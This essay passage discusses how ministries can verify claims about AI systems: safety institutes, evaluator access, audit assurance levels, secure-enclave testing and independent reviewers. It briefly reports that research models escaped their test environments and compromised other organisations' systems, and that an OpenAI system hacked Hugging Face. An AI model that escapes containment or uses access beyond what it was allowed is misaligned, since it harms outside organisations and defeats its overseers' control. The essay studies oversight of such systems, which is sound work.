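Staged tests need experts who are ready when a claim arrives. The US Energy Department had to assemble a new panel to judge cold fusion in 1989, and the review took six months. Several governments now have permanent institutes that test AI models, including Britain's AI Security Institute, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. They can measure how often a model's claims are right, which gives other agencies a base rate. But agencies can't expect the institutes' staff to judge a new enzyme, or to assess an attack on encryption as well as the NSA's mathematicians can.

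The institutes also depend on the laboratories for information. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, August 2026), Holz argues that the most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

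The next month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for their access. Access alone is not enough, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Elf, for example, gave physicists access to the oil project but did not ask them to test the detector.

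*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Stating the level would help a ministry see how much an audit could have missed. Checking earlier could also help. Chipmakers measure a wafer after each manufacturing step, so they know which step went wrong. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that AI evaluation should work the same way, instead of mostly testing finished models.

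Outsiders can sometimes test a secret system without seeing inside it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an evaluation institute, tested a Google model in a secure enclave. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that hides its contents from the machine's operator. Both sides first approved the code. The model and AVERI's questions then entered the enclave encrypted, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This arrangement kept AVERI from copying the model and Google from preparing it for the questions.

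A health ministry could use the same method to test a company's secret program for predicting which drugs are toxic, with unpublished laboratory results as the questions. However, AVERI's test used a small model, and its result depends on the security of Google's hardware because Google owned the enclave.

### When the laboratory chooses its own reviewers

A company that owns an AI system often pays for the review of its claims. METR, a non-profit evaluator, used $400,000 worth of AI processing to investigate how an OpenAI system had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paid for that processing, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). This does not mean that METR's findings were wrong, but an evaluator that needs a company's money for its next investigation has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody mentions it.

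Choosing the reviewers can distort the evidence even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose a competent reviewer approves 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so one approval has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. A laboratory privately consults five reviewers and publishes only the most favourable opinion. If the claim is false, at least one will approve it 67% of the time:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Suppose a laboratory consults several experts and publishes only a favourable review. If the claim is true, at least one expert will almost certainly approve it. If there is also a two-in-three chance that at least one would approve a false claim, the published approval has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. A ministry that receives such a review should ask for the names of everyone the laboratory consulted and for all their opinions. The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice papers made this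 easier by publishing their names and reasoning.

The ministry would do better to choose the reviewers itself and pay them a fixed fee whatever they conclude. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had always hired their own auditors, provide good evidence for this. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from ending the factories' choice of auditor.

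Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a common standards body to test models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). If the companies paid into a shared fund and had no say in who tested which model, the body could work much like the Gujarat scheme. But if they also appointed its leaders, it would have the same conflict of interest as a reviewer hired by one company. California has instead passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

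Strict independence rules could leave too few qualified reviewers. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) points out that most experts on the safety of advanced AI work for the companies that build it. A ministry could let a company's staff explain the evidence to a panel without giving them a vote. It could also let the company object to a reviewer who works for a competitor, but limit the number of objections so the company can't remove every likely critic.
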